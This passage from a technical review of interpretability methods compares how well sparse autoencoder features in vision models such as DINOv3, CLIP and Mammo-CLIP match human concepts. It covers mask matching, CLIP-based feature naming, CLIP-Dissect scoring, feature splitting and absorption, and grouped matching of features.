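|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 379 | 0.224 | 0.264 | 40 |
| Matryoshka | 6.5 | 0.319 | 0.450 | 68 |
| Matryoshka with TopK | 64 | 0.389 | 0.576 | 87 |

Even the best of these dictionaries has no good detector for 64 of the 151 classes. Detecting the other 87 takes at most 87 features, or about 0.5 per cent of the dictionary.

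The table doesn't isolate the effect of nesting, because sparsity also varies. Mencattini and colleagues' results suggest that a ReLU dictionary with 379 active features per patch would match poorly whatever its other properties. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, since the Matryoshka dictionary with 64 active features did better than the one with 6.5.

The plain dictionary did worse than *k*-means on one measure, purity. The patches closest to a cluster's centre are similar by construction, so they will often show the same class. However, *k*-means assigns each patch to only one cluster, and a varied class such as "wall" probably spreads over many clusters. Each cluster's top 16 patches would then mostly show one class, but the cluster would miss most of that class's patches. *K*-means would therefore seem the better method to someone who looks only at the top few images.

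The features' advantage over PCA may come partly from having more candidates to match to each mask, since 1,024 dimensions allow at most 1,024 principal components, a sixteenth of the number of features.

The main table does not include raw neurons as a baseline, although the same test would work on the 1,024 neurons in the model's last layer. The experiment shows that sparse autoencoders match human concepts better than three other decompositions of the same activations, but not that they match better than the raw neurons. That comparison is needed to claim that features are more monosemantic than neurons.

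Beattie and colleagues defend the rule that each class must rely on a single feature, even though it favours methods whose individual units carry meaning. They argue that a scientist browsing a dictionary looks at one feature at a time, so information spread over several features is of little use for discovery. This is a good reason for the rule in their setting, but under this rule a low score for PCA doesn't show that the information is missing from its components.

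### Other models

Matching also depends on the vision model. Beattie and colleagues repeated the ADE20K test on three sizes of DINOv3, using Matryoshka dictionaries of 16,384 features each time:

| DINOv3 model | Neurons | Active features per patch | Reconstruction error | mAP | Coverage at AP 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 95 | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.245 |
| Base | 768 | 90 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.430 |
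| Large | 1,024 | 6.5 | 0.702 | 0.319 | 0.450 |

The error is the normalised squared error, so lower is better. The larger models' activations were harder to reconstruct, but their features were easier to match to classes. Most of the improvement in matching came between the small and base models, where sparsity was nearly equal. The large model improved little on the base model. Its dictionary was also much sparser, so it is hard to say what the extra size contributed. Beattie and colleagues note that the comparison is also complicated by training computation, which is greater for larger models because their autoencoders have longer input vectors.

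All three models learned from the same larger DINOv3 model, so results from them are weak evidence about vision transformers in general. Dictionaries trained on activations from Perception Encoder, which Meta trained on images paired with text, matched ADE20K's classes much less well than those trained on DINOv3. One possible reason is that training against captions does less to make the model represent what each patch shows. Another is the choice of layer, since Perception Encoder's best embeddings are not at the output, according to the title of the paper that introduced it. In either case, a score on one model, whether low or high, doesn't show how well sparse autoencoders will work on others.

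### Body parts of fish

ADE20K's classes are everyday things that also appear in ImageNet. To test more specialised concepts, Beattie and colleagues used FishVista, a collection of fish photographs in which experts have outlined ten body parts. They trained new autoencoders on 56,300 fish images and tested them on 4,600 others that had outlines.

A Matryoshka dictionary reached an mAP of 0.610 and a purity of 0.931 on the fish. Nine of the ten parts had a feature with an AP of at least 0.3. On ADE20K, the same type of dictionary reached an mAP of 0.319, with a purity of 0.808 and 45 per cent coverage. The autoencoder had received no information about anatomy, so the fish result is good evidence that its features can match distinctions that specialists make.

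The two mAP figures are not directly comparable. With ten parts instead of 151 classes and a fish in every photograph, each part probably covers a larger share of the patches, and even a random ranking gets higher AP on common concepts. The autoencoder also had an easier task because it trained on the same kind of picture as the test images.

Parts that covered many patches had high AP, but the dictionary recovered rare parts poorly. Beattie and colleagues conclude that research on rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or autoencoders that learn rare features more efficiently. A plausible explanation is that a feature that improves the reconstruction of only a few patches barely lowers the total training error, so training does little to favour it.

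But AP is lower for rare parts even when the feature detects them equally well. Suppose a feature fires on 80 per cent of the patches that show a part and on 1 per cent of all others. If the part covers 10 per cent of the patches, precision is 0.90. If it covers 0.5 per cent, the same rates give a precision of only 0.29, because false alarms now outnumber correct detections. To find out how much of the decline comes from the autoencoder, one would have to compare hit rates and false-alarm rates for common and rare parts, or compare each feature with a classifier trained on the same part.

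### Findings on mammograms

In medicine, the concept of interest may be rare as well as small, and it is important to know whether a feature responds to the lesion or to something else in the image. Nakka (2025) tested this in *Mammo-SAE* using Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their radiology reports. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, not a vision transformer, but it also produces a grid of activation vectors that an autoencoder can process one position at a time. The autoencoder had 16,384 features for 2,048 neurons.

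The test images came from VinDr-Mammo, which contains about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, with annotations for masses and suspicious calcifications. Nakka first used image-level labels to select features. He averaged each feature's activation over all positions in all images that contained a given finding, and kept the ten features with the highest averages. He then used the annotated boxes to check whether those features were active where the finding was. For each heatmap, he kept the top 5 per cent of values, drew rectangles around them, and counted a rectangle as correct if its IoU with an annotated box was at least 0.25.

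He did this for two versions of Mammo-CLIP, the original one and one that had received further training to detect the finding. The scores are average precision for the rectangles, here summarised over the ten features:

| Finding | Version of the model | Mean of the ten | Best of the ten | Features below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious calcification | original | 0.033 | 0.085 | 3 |
| Suspicious calcification | further trained | 0.107 | 0.278 | 3 |
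| Mass | original | 0.028 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Mass | further trained | 0.168 | 0.316 | 3 |

A feature can therefore be among the most active in images with a mass and never mark the mass itself. Three of the ten mass features in the further-trained model scored exactly zero. Nakka traced feature 15,699, which was on the calcification list, to a background region. It was persistently active in images with and without calcifications, and it made the list because the ranking uses only the average activation in images with calcifications. Ranking by the difference in average activation between the two groups would have moved it down.

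The scores also differ from Nakka's visual assessment of the heatmaps. Nakka judged that seven of the ten calcification features were strongly active inside the annotated region and that the mass features aligned only weakly, yet the mass features have the higher scores. The size of the findings may explain this. A heatmap centred on a tiny finding can look well aligned, but the active area around the finding lowers the IoU. If the top 5 per cent of positions form a single block, a calcification that covers less than 1.25 per cent of the image can't reach an IoU of 0.25, even when it lies entirely inside the block.

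Nakka takes the higher scores after further training as a sign that such training brings features closer to the clinical findings. That may be right, but the comparison favours the further-trained model. To save computation, he trained a single autoencoder on the version that had learned to detect calcifications and reused it for all the others. Some of the original model's scores may be low only because the autoencoder was not trained on its activations.

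He also tested how much the model's predictions depend on the selected features. In several cases, keeping only about ten and setting the rest to zero almost restored the original accuracy, while removing more than ten lowered it sharply. The selected features matter to the prediction, but some respond to background. Testing accuracy alone would not have shown that the model relied partly on the wrong parts of the image.

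## Naming features by CLIP similarity

Masks can only match features to concepts that someone has outlined. Researchers avoid this limit by using CLIP's text encoder. They use it in two procedures that are easy to confuse because both take a list of words and return one word with a similarity score.

Nearest-word naming labels a feature with the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the feature's direction. It needs no images, but because it relies on the direction, it works only for certain dictionaries trained on CLIP. CLIP-Dissect instead uses the feature's activations on a large set of images, so it works for any vision model.

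### The word closest to a feature's direction

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used nearest-word naming to build image classifiers whose reasons people can read. They trained a ReLU autoencoder on the embeddings that CLIP produces for CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They then embedded CLIP-Dissect's usual list of 20,000 English words with CLIP's text encoder $T$. If $p_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $V$ is the word list, the feature's name is

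$$s_j = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos\big(p_j, T(v)\big) = \arg\max_{v \in V} \frac{p_j \cdot T(v)}{\lVert p_j \rVert\, \lVert T(v) \rVert}$$

(The paper prints this formula with a minimum, but its text and diagram both specify the highest similarity.)

Their decoder has no offset, so if feature $j$ were the only active one, the reconstruction would be a multiple of $p_j$. We can think of that vector as the embedding of an imaginary image that shows only the feature's concept. Since CLIP was trained to place images close to their captions, the word closest to that vector should be a good caption.

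This reasoning requires $p_j$ and $T(v)$ to lie in the same space, which is true only if the autoencoder was trained on CLIP's final embeddings. In the Base size of CLIP, a middle-layer feature's direction has 768 numbers and a word's embedding has 512, so their cosine isn't defined. Even if the lengths matched, the cosine would be meaningless because the coordinates of the two spaces don't correspond. DINO has no text space to compare its features with.

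In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used a workaround for the last layer of CLIP. They took features from the class token just before the final normalisation and projection, and passed each feature's direction through those two steps to reach the shared space. This treats the feature as if it were the only one active, although in a real image the normalisation depends on all the active features together. They used the resulting similarities to estimate which of CLIP's outputs a feature supports. CLIP's scores fell less when they removed features in order of this similarity than when the order also accounted for each feature's effect on the particular image.

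Many of the names in Rao and colleagues' examples are convincing. The images that most activate the feature named "asleep" come from four datasets and show sleeping animals of various species. However, these features had high cosine similarity to their names. Rao and colleagues also sampled features with high, intermediate and low similarity, and asked people whether each feature's top images had a common theme and, if so, whether the name described it. Features with lower similarity were less consistent, and some consistent features had poor names. The cosine similarity is therefore a useful indication of how far to trust a name. Their main experiments used a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, so this is only indirect evidence about vision transformers.

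The name also depends on the other words on the list. Two features received the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the list, each feature got the more specific name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a prominent bridge of the matching type. A longer list can fix names that are too general, but some features have no suitable word at all.

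### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's training only requires an image to be more similar to its own caption than to other captions, and in practice images and texts occupy different regions of the shared embedding space. Even an excellent name therefore has a cosine similarity well below 1.

The effect on naming is easier to see if each word's embedding is split into the average embedding of all words, $m$, and the word's departure from it, $t_v$. If $p_j$ and the word embeddings all have length 1, then

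$$\cos\big(p_j, T(v)\big) = p_j \cdot m + p_j \cdot t_v$$

The term $p_j \cdot m$ is the same for every word, so it can't change which word comes first for a given feature, but it differs between features. A feature that points towards the text region is more similar to every word, including the wrong ones, and more easily passes a fixed cutoff. The offset also reduces the ratio between the scores of competing words. If two words contribute 0.40 and 0.15, the ratio is 2.7, but adding an offset of 0.10 to both lowers it to 2.

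A common remedy is to subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding, so that each is measured relative to the average for its type. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* does this, but its autoencoder also subtracts a learned vector from its input, and strictly one should subtract the same vector from the word embeddings. With this second subtraction, similarities were about 0.1, with the highest at 0.15 to 0.2. Without it, correct names scored above 0.42, although more than 95 per cent of the words kept the same best-matching feature. A similarity cutoff is therefore meaningful only for the preprocessing with which it was chosen.

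Centring removes only the average difference between images and texts. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image and text embeddings together. Most of the features activated only for images or only for text. An image-only feature still has a nearest word, but that word may not activate it.

### Checks before accepting a name

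Nearest-word naming gives every feature a name, however poor the match. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds three checks, which it applies to dictionaries trained on the final image embeddings of a large CLIP vision transformer:

- The cosine similarity between the feature and the word must exceed 0.42.
- The best word must be more than twice as similar to the feature as the second-best word.
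- Each feature keeps only its most similar word, so that "bird" and "birdie" don't count as two concepts for the same feature.

Feature 3,552, one of those that passed, is named "smile", with a similarity of 0.59. The images and captions that most activate it are both about smiling. The paper also reports features named "trio", for groups of three, and "germany". An open word list can thus cover concepts that Broden lacks, such as countries.

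Very few features pass all three checks, and larger dictionaries do no better:

| Dictionary | 6,144 features | 12,288 features | 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 238 (3.9%) | 232 (1.9%) | 238 (1.0%) |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 134 (2.2%) | 126 (1.0%) | 127 (0.5%) |
| Matryoshka, more weight on sparse reconstructions | 140 (2.3%) | 132 (1.1%) | 121 (0.5%) |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 125 (2.0%) | 128 (1.0%) | 98 (0.4%) |
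| ReLU, medium sparsity penalty | 29 (0.5%) | 19 (0.2%) | 7 (0.03%) |

The percentages are label yields, meaning the share of features that get an accepted name under these rules. For the TopK dictionaries, the number of accepted names hardly changes when the dictionary size quadruples, so the yield falls to about a quarter. The ReLU dictionary in the table has a much lower yield than the others. This agrees with the mask results, where less sparse dictionaries also matched concepts less well.

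The 98 per cent of features without an accepted name are not necessarily meaningless. The word list contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a feature that responds perfectly to blue could fail the second check because several words describe it equally well. The paper says that the structure of the list rules out firm conclusions. Without the second check, the Matryoshka dictionary with 140 accepted names has 237, and the largest version has 259. The larger dictionary then has slightly more named features than the smaller one, instead of slightly fewer. In both dictionaries, though, most of the features added this way have no single word on the list that fits them well.

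### Comparing activations with CLIP's ratings

CLIP-Dissect avoids the problem of mismatched spaces by comparing two lists that each have one number per image. The first list contains CLIP's similarity between each image and a given word. The second contains the unit's activation on each image, which Oikarinen and Weng usually compute by averaging the activation map.

The cosine between the two lists, the obvious measure of fit, works badly. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, the cosine picked the right name for 15.9 per cent of neurons. They think it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their own score, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), picked the right name for 95.0 per cent of neurons on the same images.

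SoftWPMI first converts CLIP's similarities into probabilities $p(t \mid x)$ that add up to 1 over the word list. It also gives each image a weight $q_j(x)$, the probability that the image is a genuine example of what unit $j$ detects. The weight falls evenly from 0.998 for the image that most activates the unit to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The score of word $t$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(t, j) = \sum_x \log\Big(1 + q_j(x)\big(p(t \mid x) - 1\big)\Big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

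The sum is high if the word fits all of the unit's example images. An image with $q = 1$ adds $\log p(t \mid x)$ to the sum, and an image with $q = 0$ adds nothing. The second term lowers the score of words that fit many units. The method estimates $p(t)$ by averaging the probability that the word fits a unit's example images over all units in the layer. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 1.

Suppose the list has only three words, there are four images, and a feature activates on two of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the weights here are lower than the real ones:

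| Image | Activation | $q$ | $p$("zebra") | $p$("stripes") | $p$("animal") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd of zebras | 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Zebra, close up | 7 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Striped shirt | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

For "zebra", the first image gives $1 + 0.9 \times (0.45 - 1) = 0.505$ and the second gives $1 + 0.8 \times (0.40 - 1) = 0.52$. Their product is 0.263. The same calculation gives 0.052 for "stripes" and 0.286 for "animal", so without the second term the feature would be named "animal". Suppose the averages over all features are 0.02 for "zebra", 0.03 for "stripes" and 0.20 for "animal", which is higher because many features respond to some kind of animal. Dividing by these averages gives 13.1, 1.7 and 1.4, and the logarithms are 2.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the feature is named "zebra".

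In this example, the feature does not respond to the dog, although the word "animal" fits the dog very well. That is good evidence against "animal", but the score does not reflect it because the dog has no influence on the sum. Only the correction for common words keeps the name from being too general, and that correction depends on what the other features in the dictionary respond to.

The procedure does not depend on how the model under study represents images, so it works equally well for DINO and for the middle layers of any model. Oikarinen and Weng also ran it on a vision transformer trained on class labels, where the neurons with the clearest names often responded to places such as kitchens or highways.

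The images don't have to show the concept. With a set of small photographs that included no dogs, the method gave 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons the correct breed, because the neuron and CLIP both respond slightly more to some of these images than to others. A label can therefore name something that none of the images contains.

Some errors come from things that usually occur together. The method named one early-layer neuron "zebra", although it was probably detecting stripes. If a stripe detector responds most strongly to zebras, and the set has at least a hundred pictures of them, the calculation leaves out other striped things, such as shirts. The method also missed a neuron that responded to white backgrounds. Averaging over the activation map discards the location of the response, which could have shown that a unit was active on the background instead of the object.

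Features that rarely activate cause a problem similar to the one with Network Dissection's fixed threshold. If a feature activates on only 20 images, the other 80 places in its top hundred go to images with an activation of zero, in arbitrary order. With the published weights, each of these images counts almost as much as a genuine example. On ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, this affects every feature that is active on fewer than 0.2 per cent of them. Setting $q$ to zero wherever the feature is inactive would solve the problem.

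### CLIP-Dissect scores for a whole dictionary

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses the CLIP-Dissect score of a feature's best word to measure how interpretable the feature is. The features came from a Matryoshka dictionary of 65,536, trained on layer 22 of a large CLIP vision transformer, and the word list was Broden's 1,197 concepts. A separate test measured whether activating a feature pushes a language model's answers towards that feature's label.

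About 61 per cent of the features (40,166) had low interpretability, meaning they scored below the dictionary's own average. This share reflects the shape of the score distribution more than the quality of the features, since it would stay the same if every score doubled. A share above 50 per cent shows that a minority of high-scoring features raises the average. For a dictionary trained on DINOv2, the share was 57 per cent.

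A fixed cutoff would be more informative, but it is hard to carry over from one study to another. Oikarinen and Weng chose one by asking people to rate the labels of neurons in two convolutional networks. Labels that scored above 0.16 were good enough on average, and 70 to 78 per cent of neurons passed. Kulkarni and colleagues' dictionary had an average score of 0.154 with the usual CLIP model. With six other models of the same general type, the average for the same features ranged from 0.176 to 0.220. The average is therefore just below the cutoff with the usual model and above it with the other six.

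An average score can also obscure how many features are dead, meaning they do nothing. A TopK dictionary of the same size scored slightly higher on average than the Matryoshka one (0.162 compared with 0.154), but 52,965 of the TopK features were dead, leaving only 12,571 to label. The Matryoshka dictionary had four dead features.

Low-scoring features still contribute to the autoencoder's reconstruction. Kulkarni and colleagues set features to zero one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, removing a low-scoring feature raised the error about five times as much as removing a high-scoring one. Keeping only the well-named features therefore loses a disproportionate share of what the dictionary reconstructs.

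Kulkarni and colleagues also counted how many words from each list CLIP-Dissect found in the dictionary. It found 1,153 of Broden's 1,197 concepts, but only 1,857 of 3,000 common English words and 5,596 of 20,000. They conclude that the dictionary covers simple visual concepts well and larger vocabularies poorly. However, they mention no minimum score for a word to count as found. If there was none, a word only had to be the best available name for one feature, even if the match was poor. That is a much weaker requirement than in the mask experiments, where some feature had to detect the concept well. With 65,536 features and 1,197 words, nearly complete coverage would not be surprising. The low coverage of the longer lists is also hard to interpret, since many common English words don't describe anything visible.

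### A version of CLIP whose units respond to words

Qin and colleagues instead make CLIP itself sparse. They enlarge its final embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296, set negative values to zero, and train the model from scratch on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Training uses only CLIP's usual objective of matching images to their texts, with no decoder or reconstruction error. In the sparser of their two main models, about 0.5 per cent of the units are active at a time.

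Because the image and text encoders share 55,296 units, a word can activate a unit directly. To name each unit, Qin and colleagues passed 98,619 words through the text encoder and found which ones activated the unit most. The word list combined 20,000 common English words with the first word of each group of synonyms in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. They then compared each unit's top words with its top images from a sample of 80,000.

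Most of the units responded to both images and text. Qin and colleagues report that the top words and top images agreed for most units. They give examples such as "dog", "cat" and "David Beckham", but no percentage. One unit responds to images of British currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mainly the names of cities. Using only the top word would label this unit as a single city, so it is better to look at several top words.

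Sparsity had little effect on the model's accuracy. On ImageNet, the sparse versions classified 77.0 and 77.1 per cent of images correctly without task-specific training, compared with 78.0 per cent for an ordinary CLIP trained the same way. Over six standard tests, they did as well as the ordinary model or slightly better.

The agreement between words and images results directly from training, which rewards the model for giving an image and its caption similar activations. This agreement makes units easier to name, but it doesn't show that CLIP models already in use contain the same concepts. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't transfer directly to those models. Their method requires training a new CLIP, whereas a sparse autoencoder can be added to an existing one.

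### When CLIP is both the model and the judge

In several of these studies, CLIP supplies both the features and their names. A wrong label can then look right because the same error affects both the labelling and the check. For example, when "bridge" was missing from the list, the closest word to a suspension bridge feature in CLIP's text space was "lisbon". CLIP would probably also rate the feature's top images as a good match for "lisbon", since the same association is behind both results.

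CLIP's text encoder is the right tool for finding which word a direction moves CLIP's output towards, even if people would choose a different word. But a claim that a feature detects suspension bridges in photographs needs evidence from outside CLIP.

The procedure isn't circular for DINO, because CLIP is a different model, but the labels can still be no better than CLIP's labelling. The 95 per cent accuracy on ImageNet classes shows that CLIP labels common objects reliably when the right name is on a short list. Accuracy was lower on a network trained to recognise places. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58 per cent of the final-layer neurons when Broden supplied both the images and the word list. Network Dissection managed only 44 per cent, even though it had the human annotations.

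A separate model can also score the labels. Dreyer and colleagues used Mobile-CLIP-S2 to label features from several other CLIP models, comparing the average embedding of each feature's top images with the embeddings of the candidate labels. They warn that Mobile-CLIP-S2 may have learned misleading associations or may confuse the meanings of ambiguous words. All such scoring models learn from images paired with text, so they may well share some errors, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it appears.

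In Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison of seven judges, the CLIP model that the features came from gave them the lowest average score. Their DINOv2 dictionary also scored higher than the CLIP one, at 0.194 compared with 0.154. If CLIP strongly favoured its own features, one would expect the opposite in both cases. Both comparisons are limited, because different judges may use the scale differently and the two dictionaries describe different models. But there is no sign that judging its own features inflates CLIP's scores overall, although individual labels can still be wrong for the reason described above.

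The risk is greater when CLIP's ratings also serve as the training target. Kulkarni and colleagues added units to their dictionary and trained them to reproduce a smaller CLIP model's ratings for chosen words. These units scored 0.323, about twice the average of the original features. The improved dictionary beat the original under all seven judges, so the gain doesn't depend on one model. But the added units were trained to imitate one CLIP-like model and graded by another, so their score mostly shows that they learned to imitate it.

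*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels more independently, using new images. It has an image generator draw what a label describes, then checks whether the unit responds more to these pictures than to ordinary photographs. Kopf and colleagues first tried this on output neurons with known classes. In one network, the neuron responded more strongly to the generated picture than to the photograph in 98 per cent of pairs when the label was correct, and in 47 per cent when it was random. CLIP doesn't score the labels, but Kopf and colleagues did use CLIP similarity between generated and real images to help choose the wording of the prompts.

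People are the most independent judges, but they aren't perfectly reliable either. When Oikarinen and Weng asked online workers to rate labels from 1 to 5, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57, and labels picked at random still averaged 2.61. With annotated images, nobody has to rate each label. Rao and colleagues ran a small test on scenes that people had annotated with attributes. They named features from the list of attributes, dropped the weakest matches and compared the result with the annotations. The overlap, measured in the same way as IoU, was 18.3 per cent. When CLIP matched images and attributes directly, without an autoencoder, the overlap was only 22.0 per cent, so on attributes like these a feature could match CLIP perfectly and still differ from people's annotations most of the time.

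## Matching when concepts and features do not pair one to one

Most of the scores described so far compare one feature with one concept. This works when the dictionary has a single feature for the concept, but training does not ensure this. Several features may together represent a concept well, but the concept then gets a low score because the best of them covers only part of it. Conversely, one feature sometimes responds to things that the vocabulary lists under several names.

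### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a concept dataset has 100 photographs of dogs. The dictionary has no general dog feature, but it has separate features for terriers, spaniels, hounds and all other dogs. These fire on 40, 30, 20 and 10 of the photographs, respectively, and on nothing else. The best single match for "dog" is the terrier feature, which has perfect precision but a recall of 0.40, giving an F1 of 0.57. The four features combined have perfect precision and recall.

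Feature splitting is the division of one concept among several more specific features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in a study of a one-layer language model. Splitting can reflect a real distinction in the model, which may represent terriers and spaniels separately. In that case, a smaller dictionary would merge them for lack of room. But splitting can also be a side effect of the pressure towards sparsity, since representing a frequent combination of properties with one feature requires fewer active features than representing each property separately.

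Absorption is harder to notice because the dictionary does have a general feature, but it misses some cases. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives an example, based on work by Chanin and colleagues, in which an autoencoder may learn "animal except dog" and "dog" instead of "animal" and "dog".

An animal feature can stay at zero on dogs because this allows a sparser reconstruction. Suppose the model represents every animal with a direction $a$, and adds a perpendicular direction $d$ if the animal is a dog, both of length 1. With one feature for each direction, reconstructing a dog takes two active features, whose activations add up to 2. If the dog feature instead points along $a + d$, it can reconstruct the dog equally well on its own, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The animal feature is then not needed for dogs and stays at zero.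 If 30 of 100 animal photographs show dogs, the animal feature's F1 for "animal" is at most 0.82.

A gap alone doesn't prove absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a test for it in language models that uses features for a word's first letter. Researchers look for words that the main feature misses but a linear classifier gets right. If another feature fires on such a word and points in nearly the same direction as the classifier, it has absorbed the word. The test isn't specific to language, so one could run it on images with a classifier for "animal".

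The absorbing feature also need not be a subtype of the general one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), another study of language models, describes a feature that sometimes replaced the one for words starting with "s". It fired on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56 per cent started with that letter. Combining such a feature with the general one would catch some missed cases but also add many false positives.

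*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of absorption in vision models. Grandien and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, and on patches from the image encoder of Gemma 4, a multimodal model. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. In the TopK dictionary for CLIP, about a third of the features had such a link, and most of the links made sense. But when the specific feature was strongly active, the general one tended to be more weakly active, which they call soft absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced complete absorption but remained prone to the soft form. The study can't show how common complete absorption is, because a general feature that is always off when the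 specific one is on would never get a link.

Soft absorption weakens the general animal feature but leaves it above zero, so it doesn't affect scores that count any activation as a detection. It can lower average precision, since images of dogs may then rank below images with no animal. It can also push activations on dogs below a fixed threshold such as Network Dissection's top 0.5 per cent.

### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

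Klotz and colleagues deal with splitting by matching each concept to a small group of features. Simply taking the features with the highest individual scores works badly, because they often detect the same images. Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, instead adds one feature at a time and chooses it by what the group still misses:

1. List all images that show the concept. At the start, all of them are unexplained.
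2. Find the feature whose active images best fit the unexplained ones.
3. Join this feature to the group with OR, so that the group counts as active wherever at least one of its features is.
4. If the group's F1 for the whole concept has not risen, reject the new feature and stop.
5. Otherwise, remove the images that the feature explains from the list and return to step 2, unless the group has reached its maximum size.

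Suppose a concept appears in ten images. Feature A fires on five of them and on nothing else. Feature B fires on three of the remaining five and on one image without the concept. Feature C fires on one of the last two and on four images without the concept.

| Group | Correct images | Wrong images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A or B | 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
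| A or B or C | 9 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The algorithm accepts B and rejects C, so the match for this concept is "A or B", with an F1 of 0.84 instead of 0.67. On its own, B looks like a poor match, with an F1 of 0.43 on all ten images. It looks useful only in step 2, where its F1 on the five unexplained images is 0.67.

OR can add detections but can't remove them, so every wrong image stays in the group for good. An early choice with many false alarms therefore does lasting damage. Suppose one feature fires on eight of the ten images and on six wrong ones, while another fires on four of the ten and on no wrong ones. The broad feature has the higher F1, 0.67 compared with 0.57. But a group that starts with it can never exceed 0.77, even if later features find the two missing images without further mistakes. To avoid this, Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing features by a score that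 gives precision more weight:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. With $\beta = 0.5$, the narrow feature scores 0.77 and the broad one 0.61, so the narrow one comes first. The stopping rule still uses F1.

Joining features with OR suits a concept that has split into kinds, like the dogs above. It doesn't suit a concept that combines two properties. Klotz and colleagues themselves illustrate splitting with "striped belly", which a dictionary may represent with one feature for stripes and another for the belly. Suppose the stripe feature fires on 40 images, the belly feature on 50, and both on exactly the 20 that show a striped belly. The stripe feature alone has an F1 of 0.67. "Stripes or belly" has an F1 of 0.44, because it includes plain bellies and striped wings, while "stripes and belly" would be perfect. The algorithm stops at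 the stripe feature, so even this method can understate what the dictionary contains. (The paper's formula for the overall score prints AND, but the algorithm and the rest of the paper use OR.)

### Results for birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues tested the method on the CUB bird attributes and the COCO objects, using class tokens from a large CLIP model and a small DINOv2 model. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features. All except JumpReLU, which learns its own thresholds, were set to 32 active features per image, the average number of attributes in a CUB photograph. A group could contain up to three features. They report the average F1 over all concepts, minus the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a larger dictionary matches more concepts by chance.

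Groups of features scored higher than single features for every variant, on both datasets and with both models. On the bird dataset, the advantage was larger for DINOv2 than for CLIP, and single DINOv2 features matched poorly at every dictionary size. In one example, from a TopK dictionary of 256 features for CLIP, the top four images for the single feature matched to "horse" included a dog, while the top four for the group all showed horses.

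More features did not always help. On the bird attributes, the best dictionary size depended on the variant, and the pattern was the same for CLIP and DINOv2:

| Variant | Size with the best match on CUB |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 256 |
| BatchTopK | 512 |
| TopK | 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | still rising at 4,096 |

Reconstruction error on test images also grew with dictionary size for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Klotz and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger dictionaries overfitted, learning details of the training photographs that did not carry over to new ones. On COCO, whose scenes are more varied, matching generally improved with dictionary size and then levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 features for most variants. Much of the other work on vision uses far larger dictionaries, with 16,384 or more features, so these results are weak evidence about what happens at that scale.

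Sparsity also affected the scores. With 1,024 TopK features on CLIP, the bird scores were highest with 16 or 32 active features per image and fell sharply above 32. The COCO scores were stable up to 32 and then fell, in line with the results for segmentation masks.

Klotz and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the full embedding as an upper bound. All the dictionaries scored well below these classifiers, even with groups of three features. Larger groups can score somewhat higher. When the algorithm could use up to 20 features per attribute, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. But a group of ten features is hard to read as a label, and Klotz and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

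Choosing features one after another matters for larger groups. For a Matryoshka dictionary of 2,048 features on COCO, a group of the ten individually best features scored 0.16 above the untrained autoencoder, compared with 0.40 when features were chosen one after another.

Grouping features cannot find a concept that the dictionary lacks. For "purple underparts", which few birds in CUB have, none of the top four images for the matched group showed the attribute. Even a high score shows only that the features and the concept occur in the same images, so Klotz and colleagues also tested their matches on edited images.

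### Features with holes in their activation maps

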